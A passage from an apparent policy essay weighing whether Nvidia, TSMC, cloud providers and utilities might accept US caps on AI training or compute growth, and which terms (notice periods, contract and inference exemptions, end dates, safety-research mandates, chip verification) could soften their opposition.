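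This fear is reasonable, because some people who want to slow AI say they hope to tighten the rules. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project lists setting a precedent as one advantage of starting early. It suggests starting with a 5% minimum for safety research and raising it to, say, 25%. It also wants governments to adjust the limits as they measure models' capabilities. It mentions limiting the supply of compute as another way to slow progress, but doesn't recommend it.

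Leicht makes nearly the opposite argument. He expects that if there is no workable way to slow AI, frightened politicians will choose blunt measures, such as shutting down a developer or banning the release of new models. The worst outcome for the industry would be something close to nationalisation, and a moderate limit now might prevent it. If a training cap made such a crackdown five percentage points less likely, Nvidia might have good reason to support it.

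Nobody knows which of these effects is larger. Nvidia will probably worry more about the precedent, because several governments have tightened chip rules after introducing them, while no government has yet nationalised a frontier developer. A serious AI accident could quickly change Nvidia's view.

### Predictable growth for companies that build slowly

A growth cap might appeal to companies whose factories and power lines take years to build. If everyone knew that compute would grow by 50% a year, these companies could plan for it and avoid gluts like the one in memory chips in 2023.

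A cap sets only a maximum, so demand could still collapse below it. TSMC would give up the profits of a boom without gaining any protection from a bust. A utility would face the same problem, although a long contract with a minimum payment protects it much better than a cap could.

A steady cap would also begin with a large drop in orders if it were well below the current trend. Companies that build slowly would suffer the most, since their new factories would be half finished. They might still prefer a cap to a temporary pause followed by a rush to catch up, without wanting either.

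### Terms that could soften opposition

Suppliers would have less reason to fight a cap if its terms protected their existing investments. Advance notice is probably the most valuable term for a chipmaker. Nvidia's supply commitments cover roughly two years of production at its expected growth rate, so two years' notice of a total cap would let it use most of that supply. A few weeks' notice would leave it with a very large stock of unwanted parts, much like its unsold H20s.

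Long notice could defeat the purpose of a cap, however. Larsen and Dean estimated the effect of an allocation cap starting in January 2027, less than two months after they published their proposal. Giving Nvidia two years' notice would be too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI within that time. It would make more sense to start a training cap quickly, since the chips can do other work, and give long notice only for limits on total compute.

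Honouring existing contracts would matter most to Oracle and CoreWeave. A training cap makes this easy, because Anthropic can still pay for the racks it has promised to rent and use them to serve customers. Under a total cap, an exemption for existing contracts could allow most of the growth the cap was meant to prevent, especially if companies rushed to sign new contracts before the cap took effect.

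An explicit exemption for inference would help chipmakers and power companies, but it wouldn't reassure them unless they expected it to last. Congress could make the exemption more credible by giving the cap an end date and requiring a vote to extend it. Supporters of a national cap might give up less than it seems by accepting an end date. The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, so a cap in the United States alone might not last much longer than a year anyway.

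The Washington think tank IFP proposes requiring developers to move resources away from certain kinds of automated AI research only if that research becomes dangerous enough. Developers could move those resources to permitted uses such as inference and new applications, which would keep the chips in use. Suppliers might accept this more readily than an immediate cap because they could hope the research would never reach the threshold.

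Another option is to require more safety research without capping anything. In Gan's baseline model, where AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Chipmakers would probably like the policy, since safety researchers use chips too, but they might like it less if developers earned less from customers and could afford fewer chips.

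Chipmakers might also help design ways to prove that chips are doing only inference. The AI Futures Project warns that if countries agreed to pause AI without preparing these tools, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. A shutdown would be much worse for cloud providers than an inspection. Nvidia could sell the verification equipment, although it has so far been reluctant to let governments decide how its chips should be monitored.

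Finally, suppliers could support a training cap on patriotic grounds. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute. If so, the United States could slow its research and still benefit from using AI more widely. Nvidia would presumably agree that the country needs more chips, but it has also spent years asking to sell chips to China, which would narrow that advantage.
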